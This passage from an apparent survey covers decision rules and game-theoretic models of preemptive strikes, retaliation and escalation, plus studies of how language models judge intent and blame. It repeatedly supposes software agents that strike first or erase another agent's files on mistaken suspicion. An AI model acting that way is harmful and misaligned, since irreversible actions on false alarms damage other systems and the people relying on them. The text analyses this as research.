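A maximin agent with a recycle bin would still strike, because its worst case is −7 if it relies on the bin and −6 if it strikes. If it could also move its files to a separate disk, it would do that instead, because moving them guarantees it 0. It would do so with every partner, losing 4 points with each benign one. An expected-value agent with all four options would never strike. It would wait when the probability of a hostile partner is below 14%, use the recycle bin between 14% and 33%, and move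 its files above 33%.

### Training against an adversary

Designers also use worst-case opponents to prepare agents for problems unrelated to hostility. A robot that learned to walk in simulation may fall on a real floor with different friction, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated all these differences as forces that push the robot off balance.

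Two learners trained in turns, with one frozen while the other improved. The protagonist learned to move a simulated body, while the adversary learned to apply forces to parts of it, such as the feet. The adversary's reward was the negative of the protagonist's.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 protagonists for each of four movement tasks and compared them with ordinary learners. The protagonists earned a higher average reward on all four, even with no adversary in the test. On an easier balancing task, the two methods performed about equally well. Worst-case training therefore did not reduce performance under ordinary conditions in these experiments, but none of the tasks involved a partner whose cooperation the robot could lose.

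An adversary that is too strong makes training less useful. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an unrestricted adversary keeps driving a simulated walker into states it can't recover from, so the walker gets little practice at walking well. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) also warn that zero-sum training can make agents overly conservative. They instead give the adversary a goal that isn't simply the opposite of the trained agent's, so that it creates difficult but solvable problems.

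### Teammates that may be adversaries

Planning for the worst case is harder in a team, because an agent that defends itself against every teammate cannot cooperate well with any of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, studied teams in which one member may be faulty or under an attacker's control. They call earlier methods overly conservative for treating all teammates as potential adversaries, since an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

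In their method, each teammate has a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial. An agent estimates the types from what it has seen, then chooses the policy π with the best average result across the possibilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid H)\ \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)$$

H is the history so far, θ is one possible assignment of types, and $\hat\pi$ is the behaviour of an adversary. The agent assumes that any adversary will act in the way that is worst for it, but it gives the possibility that others are adversaries only as much weight as the evidence supports. In the first-strike game, this rule gives the same answer as the expected-value calculation.

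Li and colleagues tested the method in a small matrix game, a task in which agents gather food together, and a StarCraft II battle. In the battle, four soldiers fought three enemies, and an adversary could take control of one of the four. The adversary learned to do as much damage as possible while the team's policy stayed fixed. Under this attack, the method performed close to the maximum achievable. Without an attack, it cooperated about as well as MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, so robustness did little or no harm to cooperation with ordinary partners.

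The comparison also included a version without the type estimates, whose soldiers split their fire between two enemies in the battle instead of concentrating on one. Across several kinds of fault and attack, the full method earned an average of 25% more reward than the comparison methods in StarCraft, and about 6% more in each of the other two tasks.

These results depend on favourable assumptions. There was at most one attacker, and a teammate's type could not change during a game. The agents learned to recognise adversaries from training games in which the true types were known. The proof that the method is at least as good as planning from the prior alone applies only as the game's length approaches infinity. Until they have enough evidence, the agents give up some protection against a teammate that behaves well at first, although the trained attackers in these tests found no way to do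 serious damage.

None of the experiments by Pinto, Wu or Li and their colleagues tested whether robust training leads to preemption. The simulated walkers had nobody to attack, and the soldiers in Li's experiment could fire only at the opposing team. The link between robust training and preemption is therefore an inference from the payoffs. Researchers could test it by training agents with and without worst-case opponents, then counting their strikes against benign partners in the first-strike game. If the inference is right, robust agents should strike when their payoff for mutual attack is −6 but not when it is −11.

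### Between trust and the worst case

Several designs protect an agent without making it plan entirely for the worst case. They are useful partly because an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game does not use what earlier rounds reveal about the opponent. Ganzfried cites experiments in which Bayesian Best Response, despite its faults, significantly outperformed equilibrium strategies against weak opponents.

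A restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the agent's model with some probability w and otherwise does whatever is worst for the agent. Suppose A's model says that B plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The best response depends on how far A trusts this model:

| Trust in the model (w) | A's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
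|---|---|---|---|
| Below 56% | All three moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| 56% to 83% | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 83% | Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

With w between 56% and 83%, A keeps two thirds of the possible gain and accepts only one third of the risk, but it gives up the guarantee of breaking even. In the first-strike game, if A's model gives B a 5% chance of striking, A would wait only if it trusted that model more than about 70%. With less trust, A would strike a stranger that is almost certainly benign according to its own model.

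Safe exploitation keeps the guarantee for the game as a whole and lets the agent risk only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. For example, suppose B sometimes forgets to move in rock-paper-scissors and forfeits a point. After three forfeits, A can play paper for three rounds, because even if it loses them all it ends up level. A can't count points won by luck toward what it can risk, since it may have bad luck later. A could lose its winnings this way, and B could forfeit a few points on purpose to make A predictable, though B could at most win those points back.

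This works badly in the first-strike game, where A's guarantee is only −6 and A has to strike to get it. If A strikes at the first meeting and B waits, A gets 2, 8 points above the guarantee. Each time A waits, it can fall at most 4 points below the guarantee, so A can then wait twice without risking a total below the guaranteed one. But by then A has already attacked a partner that meant no harm, and that partner may not stay benign.

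Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one A could have made had it known B's type. In the two-choice game, the largest regret is 4 for waiting, the loss from a miss, and 2 for striking, the loss from a false alarm. A therefore strikes if it must pick a single action. If it can randomise, it minimises its largest expected regret by striking two thirds of the time.

But unlike maximin, minimax regret depends on the size of the losses. If striking improves the payoff against a hostile B only from −10 to −9.9, the regret from waiting is 0.1, and A waits. If A can also use the recycle bin in the original game, the largest regrets are 4 for waiting, 2 for striking and 1 for the bin. A then chooses the bin, giving up 1 point of protection against a hostile B to avoid attacking a benign one. Minimax regret still doesn't depend on how likely B is to be hostile, so in the two-choice game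 A does the same thing whether one stranger in ten or one in a million is hostile.

Designers can also limit how bad the assumed adversary may be. Pinto and colleagues cap the force it can apply. With a cap of zero, their method becomes ordinary training, and with an unreasonably high cap, the adversary can always make the task impossible. M3DDPG, a method for training several agents together, assumes that the other agents' actions differ slightly from their real ones, in whichever direction harms the learner most. Either limit leaves the learner unprotected against anything worse than it allows. If A in the first-strike game estimates a 5% chance of a strike and allows for an error of 10 percentage points, it plans for 15% and waits. If it allows for 30 points, it plans for 35% and strikes.

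The limit can also vary with the situation. Wu and colleagues penalise their adversary when the walker is already close to falling:

$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\,(r_{\text{protagonist}} + R(s))$$

R(s) measures the risk in state s, for example how far the walker's body has dropped below a safe height. The adversary therefore does best by disturbing the walker without knocking it over. Across five training runs, this adversary led to much higher rewards than one that ignored risk, and one that attacked harder in risky states led to the lowest. The walker gets less practice at surviving a push when it is already off balance, which could matter if it met a real attacker.

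## When does mutual suspicion end in a first strike or in retaliation?

Mutual suspicion can end in a first strike when each agent's fear makes it more likely to attack, which gives the other more to fear. It can end in retaliation when one agent mistakes an accident for an attack and strikes back. In the cases so far, A mostly had to judge a B that wasn't judging A. Here, B may be just as unsure about A, and each may know the other is afraid.

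Preemption and retaliation involve different mistakes. A preemptive agent responds to an act it expects, so it can attack a partner that has never done any harm, whereas a retaliating agent responds to an act it believes has already happened. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving the agent the last move, after which its partner can do no more harm. A purely preemptive agent would then have no reason to strike, but a retaliating agent might still do so.

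### The burglar downstairs

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each further step in this reasoning seems to add a reason to shoot first. Schelling had already asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether rational agents who understand this predicament can still fall victim to it.

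He found that if both sides calculate and know the risks, fear doesn't build up step by step. In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20% for both, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose to wait, even after considering what the other is thinking.

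If the chance of an erratic attack is 80% for one side and 20% for the other, the less erratic side attacks in self-defence. The more erratic side would rather wait, but it foresees this attack, so it attacks too. The basic risk therefore either justifies an attack straight away or leaves both sides waiting.

Fear builds up if agents respond to danger by degrees. Schelling's examples are nervous people, groups that vote, and sides that rely on imperfect warning systems. The warning system is the closest to software. If A makes its detector more sensitive because B seems dangerous, A will have more false alarms and be more likely to attack B by mistake. B then has a reason to make its own detector more sensitive.

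Suppose each agent's chance of attacking, p, is a 2% chance of attacking by mistake plus a fraction k of the other agent's chance of attacking. Then p settles where p = 0.02 + kp, which is 4% if k is 0.5 and 20% if k is 0.9. If k is 1, p keeps rising until an attack is certain.

### How 5% becomes 100%

Fear can also spread through a population whose members tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose 5% of agents always strike. Each of the others strikes if the chance that its partner will strike exceeds its own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. All agents know this, but none knows another's threshold.

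The 5% who always strike give everyone with a threshold below 5% a reason to strike. This raises the share of strikers to 9.75%, which gives agents with slightly higher thresholds a reason to strike too. Each round changes the share from s to 0.05 + 0.95s.

| Round | Share of agents that strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 99% |

The share approaches 100%. All these rounds can take place in the agents' reasoning before anyone has moved. The agents correctly predict each other's strikes. But if A concludes from B's strike that B wanted to harm it, A is probably misattributing intent, because 95% of the agents would have waited if they had felt safe.

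Now suppose that the other agents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1. The 5% who always strike no longer give anyone else a reason to, so the share of agents that strike stays at 5%. The average threshold has risen only from 0.5 to 0.55, but the most easily frightened agents are gone. If 11% of agents always struck, however, the share would again climb to 100%.

### Arms races between peaceful sides

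Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two governments that must decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. A government that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows. It gains a small amount g if the other side stays unarmed. A government that doesn't build loses d if the other side does. If p is the chance that the other side builds, a government builds when

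$$c \le (1-p)\,g + p\,d$$

A government whose cost is below g always builds. The others would prefer that neither side build. The costs are independent, and all are below d, so building is always the best reply to a side that builds.

Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides build with certainty if

$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible cost } c$$

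They call this the multiplier condition. It generalises the threshold example, because when g is tiny, a government's threshold is roughly c/d. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 9, d is 10 and g is 0.1, only about 1% of governments would build regardless of what the other side did. But the condition holds, so every government builds.

The chain of fear stops if governments with low costs are rare enough. It also can't start if one government's preferences are peaceful and known to both sides.

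Talk can stop it too, even though nothing forces anyone to tell the truth. Baliga and Sjöström let each side first announce that it is a "dove" or a "hawk". The obvious arrangement, in which governments more inclined to build say "hawk" and the rest say "dove", fails completely and leads to a certain arms race. A less obvious one works:

| Type of government | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
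| Very tough (lowest costs) | "Dove" | Always builds |
| Fairly tough | "Hawk" | Builds only if the other side said "dove" |
| Normal | "Dove" | Builds only if the other side said "hawk" |

The very tough governments say "dove" because they want the other side to stay unarmed. The fairly tough ones care most about matching the other side's choice, and they say "hawk" to learn exactly what it will do. When both sides have said "dove", each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. The resulting gap in the range of thresholds stops the chain of fear, as in the population with no threshold below 0.1.

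If governments that always build weapons are rare enough, talking can cut the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero. Normal governments accept that a very tough one will occasionally deceive them. But the same talks can also settle into a pattern where peace holds only about half the time, or both sides can ignore what they hear. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk can't solve a problem caused by faulty warning systems, and that their result doesn't apply when striking first brings a large advantage.

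### Weapons that deter and weapons that provoke

More powerful weapons make an attack more damaging for everyone. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that whether this keeps the peace depends on how sure each side is of what the other sees.

In the model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the payoff from attacking first, W the payoff if both attack, and S the payoff from suffering a surprise attack, with F > W > S. If both groups know all the payoffs, peace can last if V is at least F. The harm a surprise attack does to its victim doesn't affect this condition, because neither group expects one.

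Now suppose each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth. A group whose estimate is only just high enough for peace can't tell whether the other's is a little higher or a little lower. For equally armed groups, peace then lasts only if

$$V - F > W - S$$

The left side is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right side is what it gains by attacking one that is about to attack. In other words, a group must prefer peace even if it sees a 50% chance of an attack. This holds however small the errors in the estimates become.

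Suppose V is 10, and that more destructive weapons lower all three conflict payoffs:

| Weapons | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Peace under slight uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −9 | −10 | −10.5 | 19 | 0.5 | Yes |

With full information, peace would be possible at every level of weaponry and most secure with the most destructive weapons. Under slight uncertainty, medium weapons cause war because they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars, but they don't test this on data.

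Unequal strength can also help keep the peace under uncertainty. If one side is far stronger, who attacks first hardly affects the result, so neither side gains much by moving first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack.

The first-strike game from earlier fails the 50% test. Attacking a peaceful agent loses A 2 points, but attacking one that is about to strike saves A 4. If these payoffs represented the two agents' whole future together, slight differences in what they knew could lead both to strike. If backups raised the payoff from suffering a surprise strike from −10 to −7 and changed nothing else, striking an attacker would save A only 1 point, and both agents could wait.

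### A conflict that ends because hostility stops being informative

None of these models explains how a conflict ends. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) shows how a single misread act can start a long conflict between two peaceful groups, and why that conflict must eventually stop.

The groups take turns, and on each turn a new member of one group chooses how to reply to the previous player and how to act towards the next one. The player sees only whether the previous player's act looked peaceful or hostile. A peaceful act looks hostile with probability e, while a hostile act never looks peaceful. Each group has a small probability, $\mu_0$, of consisting entirely of hostile members. Normal members want peace with a peaceful opponent but would rather fight than give in to a hostile one.

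A player who sees a peaceful act knows that the other group is normal, and responds peacefully. A player who sees a hostile act has to consider two explanations. The other group may be hostile, or there may have been a misreading on any earlier turn, which every player since then has passed on. After t turns, the probability that the other group is hostile is

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0 + (1-\mu_0)\left(1-(1-e)^t\right)}$$

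On the first turn, only one misreading could have occurred, so apparent hostility is strong evidence about the other group. As $t$ grows, it becomes almost certain that a misreading would already have started a conflict, even between normal groups. Hostility is then very weak evidence, and $\mu_t$ falls back towards $\mu_0$.

Suppose $\mu_0$ is 5%, e is 0.1%, and each encounter has the payoffs of the first-strike game. A conflict then develops as follows:

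1. A player from group A acts peacefully on the opening turn, but the next player, from group B, sees a hostile act.
2. The B player puts the probability that group A is hostile at 98%. It retaliates, and also acts aggressively towards the next A player.
3. That player doesn't know how the conflict began, so it does the same, and so do the players after it.
4. By turn 22, the probability of hostility has fallen to 71%, just low enough to risk a peaceful act. The player on that turn still retaliates for the last hostile act but acts peacefully towards the next player.
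5. If both groups are normal and nobody misreads this act, peace returns, and the count of turns starts again.

The player on turn 22 therefore no longer strikes first but still retaliates. Its threshold for aggression is about 71%, up from one third in the original game, because the next player can see its move before replying. Attacking a normal player now provokes a counter-attack and earns −6 instead of 2.

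The next table shows the results for other rates of misreading. The last column gives the share of turns on which a player sees a hostile act even though both groups are normal.

| Peaceful acts misread | Belief that the other group is hostile after one chance for error | Turns between fresh starts | Turns with apparent hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1 | 5% |
| 1% | 84% | 3 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 22 | 1.1% |

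Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% removes less than half of the apparent hostility. Misreadings become rarer, but players take each one more seriously, so conflicts last longer. With these payoffs, the last column never falls below 1%, however rare misreadings become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict between normal groups disappears only if the initial suspicion also shrinks towards zero. They also find that conflicts last longer when trusting a hostile opponent does more harm or when peace is worth less.

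The conflict depends on poor memory. A group that knew its own misread act had started the fighting would realise that the other side was only responding, and would make peace at once. But if players can see only a fixed number of recent acts, however large, conflicts still start and end, though less regularly. The fresh starts also don't reform a group that really is hostile, and they repeatedly expose the normal group to it.

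### When a false belief does harm

Whether misattributed intent leads to harm depends partly on the actions available to the agents. If striking first gives an advantage, even a peaceful agent has a reason not to wait. Without that advantage, an agent can wrongly suspect another for a long time and do nothing worse than watch it closely.

An irreversible response also removes the chance to correct the mistake. If A only blocks B's access for an hour, A can look at the logs and apologise, but erasing B makes reconciliation impossible. Schelling points out that governments have to decide on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, so it is always possible that they will act irrevocably on a false alarm.

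Lack of time has a similar effect. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Robert Jervis on 1914, when the continental powers believed that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage, so waiting for the other side to reveal its intentions could have meant defeat. Two storage agents that act within milliseconds could put each other in the same position unless someone builds in a delay.

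Communication helps with some causes of conflict more than others. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what each side believes. Exchanging messages can reduce the first, as in the arms-race model. A shared log that both agents trust would probably do more for the second, since talking doesn't fix a faulty sensor.

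Whether retaliation escalates depends mostly on how large each response is relative to the harm that provoked it. If each agent does 1.5 times as much harm as it has just suffered, the tenth response to an accident does 58 times as much harm as the accident did. If each does 0.8 times as much, the tenth does only 11% as much and the retaliation dies out. If each does exactly as much harm as it suffered, the retaliation never fades by itself, as happens with two tit-for-tat players after a single error.

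### Do these models fit software agents?

These models describe governments, armed groups and frightened people, and none of the papers tests them on software. Schelling warns that assuming rational behaviour may produce either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. Some of the models' other assumptions are also doubtful for software.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two sides' private costs are independent, but copies of one program may have identical preferences. If every normal agent strikes when it expects more than a third of agents to strike, then having 5% that always strike leads none of the others to strike out of fear. If 34% always strike, all the others join them at once, because none has a higher threshold that would slow the spread. Copies may also misread the same faulty log in the same way.

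Baliga and Sjöström also acknowledge that they treat a nation as a single actor with well-defined preferences, even though its people may disagree with one another. A language model may not have stable preferences either, if its choice changes with the wording of the situation. But software may be easier to inspect than a government. The arms-race model predicts that two peaceful agents could avoid the chain of fear if they could verify each other's preferences. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's poker program shows that code can be hard to interpret.

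The threshold example also requires many rounds of agents reasoning about each other's reasoning. If every agent stopped after three rounds, only 14% would strike. That share might not last if the agents met repeatedly, because they could observe it and use it as the starting point for their next decision.

Memory may be the biggest difference between software agents and the groups in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The groups' conflicts persist because nobody knows how they began, whereas software agents can keep complete records. But agent A's record of its own peaceful act doesn't show that agent B saw the act as hostile. To find out how the conflict started, they would have to compare logs, and each would have to believe the other's. Even then, better records may not bring peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a 2013 model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information about a group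 accumulates over time and the result is either permanent peace or permanent war.

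## Do language models judge intent, accident and blame correctly?

Language models can usually work out what a character in a short story knows, but their judgments of blame are unreliable when a case is ambiguous. Depending on the test, models have attributed too much intent, missed people's goals or given no clear answer.

### How the tests work

In a false-belief story, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and another character moves it. The model has to say where the first character will look. The right answer is the old place, so the model must separate what the character believes from what is true. An observer needs the same skill to judge agent B if B deletes agent A's file because it wrongly believes that A has finished with it.

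A faux pas story is closer to an accident. In one, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

The most direct test of intent and blame crosses what someone meant with what happened. Applied to the deleted file, it has four versions:

| | The file survives | The file is lost |
|---|---|---|
| B meant no harm | Neutral act | Accident |
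| B meant to destroy the file | Failed attempt | Deliberate harm |

A model is judging by the outcome if it blames B almost as much for the accident as for the deliberate harm, and by the intention if it blames B as much for the failed attempt as for the deliberate harm.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Early results were contradictory. According to *ToMBench* (2024), two groups reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief stories. Other researchers suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model gets the right answer from accidental patterns in the wording.

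In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on a set of theory of mind tests. All three models were near perfect on false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly when the researchers changed a detail, such as making a container transparent, but people also failed on half of these variants.

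GPT-4 scored below people on faux pas stories. It correctly identified the remark as hurtful, but usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it had been able to make the inference but had not committed to it.

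LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, but further tests suggested that it may have tended to assume the speaker didn't know the relevant fact. That is always the correct answer to the test's key question, so a model with this tendency gets full marks without understanding the story. A test of intent that contained only accidents would have the same flaw.

Models did worse when they had to match people's judgements of cause and permissibility. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each of 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs up and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break, although it took both children's weight to break it.

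Nie and colleagues sorted people's answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". GPT-4 matched them on 43.1% of the stories about cause and 41.9% of those about whether an act was morally permissible. On the moral stories, it did worse than always answering "ambiguous", which would have matched 47%. It did better at ranking the clear-cut moral stories, scoring a "yes" story above a "no" story 74% of the time.

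The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later, harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored just above chance. In another, models played roles and stated their characters' thoughts before speaking, and even strong models did worse than people, especially at understanding false beliefs. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

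### Too much intent for bad side effects

The Knobe effect is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often if it is bad than if it is good, even when the person who caused it had the same attitude in both cases. In one test story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Under the counterfactual definition of intent given earlier, Bill didn't intend the deaths, because he would have released the gadget even if it killed no one. For the same reason, he wouldn't have intended a good side effect.

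Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave small open models 80 such stories, half with bad side effects and half with good ones. The models rated, from 0 to 10, how intentional each effect was. Each model came in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one fine-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

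| | Gap before fine-tuning | Bad effects, after | Good effects, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap between the models' intentionality ratings for bad and good side effects was small before fine-tuning and much larger afterwards. Llama and Mistral had a smaller gap than people, but only because they also rated good side effects as fairly intentional. All four fine-tuned models rated bad side effects as more intentional than people did, though the human figures come from just 22 participants who read 20 of the stories.

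Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models, which process text in a series of layers. In the fine-tuned versions, the internal activity for good and bad side effects differed most in the middle and later layers. The researchers then ran each story through both versions, copied the text-predicting version's state after one layer into the fine-tuned version, and let the fine-tuned version finish. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma.

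Raimondi and colleagues conclude that a small set of layers holds the bias, but the experiment shows only that the remaining layers don't produce the gap by themselves. The state after a given layer depends on every layer before it, so copying it also removes whatever fine-tuning changed in those earlier layers. The copying also lowered Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 56% to 46%.

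### Too little attention to goals and circumstances

Models can make the opposite error when they have to recognise what someone is trying to do. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Llama3, Mistral and Gemma sorted social media messages about wildfires into requests for help and offers of help. One message contained a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter. Llama3 classed it as a request, apparently because it mentioned a need. When Llama3 had to state the writer's goal before classifying the message, it correctly classed it as an offer.

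This extra step raised Llama3's score from 80.8 to 88.7 out of 100 for one fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 for another. When asked directly, all three models also underestimated how much the task depended on the writer's goal. The higher scores are weaker evidence of a bias, though, because stating the goal of a message that offers help nearly gives the answer.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how models explain success and failure. Their 140,000 prompts described people who, for example, won a competition or failed a class. The model chose between two internal causes, effort and ability, and two external ones, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers measured the balance as

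$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

where each p is the probability the model gives to that cause. If a model gives effort 40%, ability 20%, difficulty 30% and luck 10%, d is 0.2, a slight preference for internal causes.

The smallest of the three main models, Aya-Expanse-8B, more often gave external causes, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B more often gave internal ones. The balance also varied with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality.

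The models' response to a second person in the story failing at the same task is more relevant to accidents. If two people fail, the task was probably harder than it looked, so an observer should blame each of them less. All three models instead shifted towards low effort or low ability as explanations. Raj and colleagues point out that their stories give too little context to have a correct explanation, but this shift is still hard to justify. Low effort is different from hostile intent, though, and the study didn't offer intent as an explanation.

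Newer models sometimes make more allowance for ignorance than people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about a patient whose heavy drinking, smoking or drug use had contributed to kidney failure. They held the patient much less responsible if the patient had no way of learning about the risk. It made little difference whether the patient had never heard of the risk or had received false information.

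People's ratings barely changed with what the patient could have known. Taking this into account may make the models look less human, but an observer should consider what the other agent knew to avoid misattributing intent. If B deleted A's file because a third agent had told it the file was a duplicate, these models would probably be more lenient than people.

### The missing test of hostile attribution

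A search of preprints found no direct test of hostile attribution bias in language models, and no study that clearly tested 2025 or 2026 models on all four combinations of intention and outcome. Such studies may exist. Lyu and colleagues came closest, but they had models score people's questionnaire answers for hostility rather than answer the questionnaire.

Researchers could improve on the human questionnaires by using ambiguous stories that have a correct answer. For example, a model that receives all the figures from the deleted-file example should put the probability of hostility at 39%. If it consistently gives higher answers, it may be biased, or it may just be bad at arithmetic. A question about faulty and working disks with the same numbers would distinguish these explanations, because a model that is only bad at arithmetic should make the same mistake about disks.

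### Blame that changes with the wording

Even a model without a consistent bias judges blame poorly if its verdict depends on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to keep the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault.

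Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, since the models also disagreed with themselves about 8% of the time when they read the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. How often a verdict changed also depended on what it had been:

| Original verdict | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
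| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

(An example elsewhere in the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", without explaining the difference.)

Much of this apparent bias towards blaming the other person may come from how common that verdict is, since it made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. A model that ignored the stories and picked verdicts at random in the same proportions would change "other person at fault" 44% of the time and each of the rarer verdicts at least 56% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also attribute the pattern to base rates and to real ambiguity in the rarer cases.

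This still matters for a storage agent that uses a model to judge a dispute, because "no one at fault" is often the right verdict on an accident and is the verdict most likely to change when the report is reworded.

Models can also be more likely to blame narrators who defend themselves. In one post, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for tea with caffeine, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

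Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55% of verdicts changed. The models gave no verdict in 21% of these replies, much as GPT-4 avoided committing to an answer on the faux pas stories. Some of the 55% is probably measurement error, because human raters agreed on how to classify only 66% of a sample of such replies.

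Extended reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different instructions.

Some changes of verdict are justified, because a judge should respond to relevant facts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant details to dilemmas, for example by turning unnamed hostages into the reader's family. Most of the 22 models became more likely to break a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and so did people. But switching from the first person to the third gives the judge no new information about who was at fault.

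### Finding the agent responsible

The Reddit posts make clear who did what, but when several software agents work together, an observer may first have to find out which of them caused the harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems of multiple language-model agents. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and the step.

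The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, among the best reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough to be useful in practice. Newer models may do better.

An observer that identifies the right agent 53.5% of the time would examine the wrong agent's motives in almost half of all failures, so it would often reach a false conclusion even if it judged intent perfectly. It could also misjudge the right agent's intent if it picked the wrong step. Suppose B deletes a file at step 8 and learns at step 12 that A still needs it. An observer that places the deletion at step 15 will think B knew A needed the file when deleting it.

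### From judging to acting

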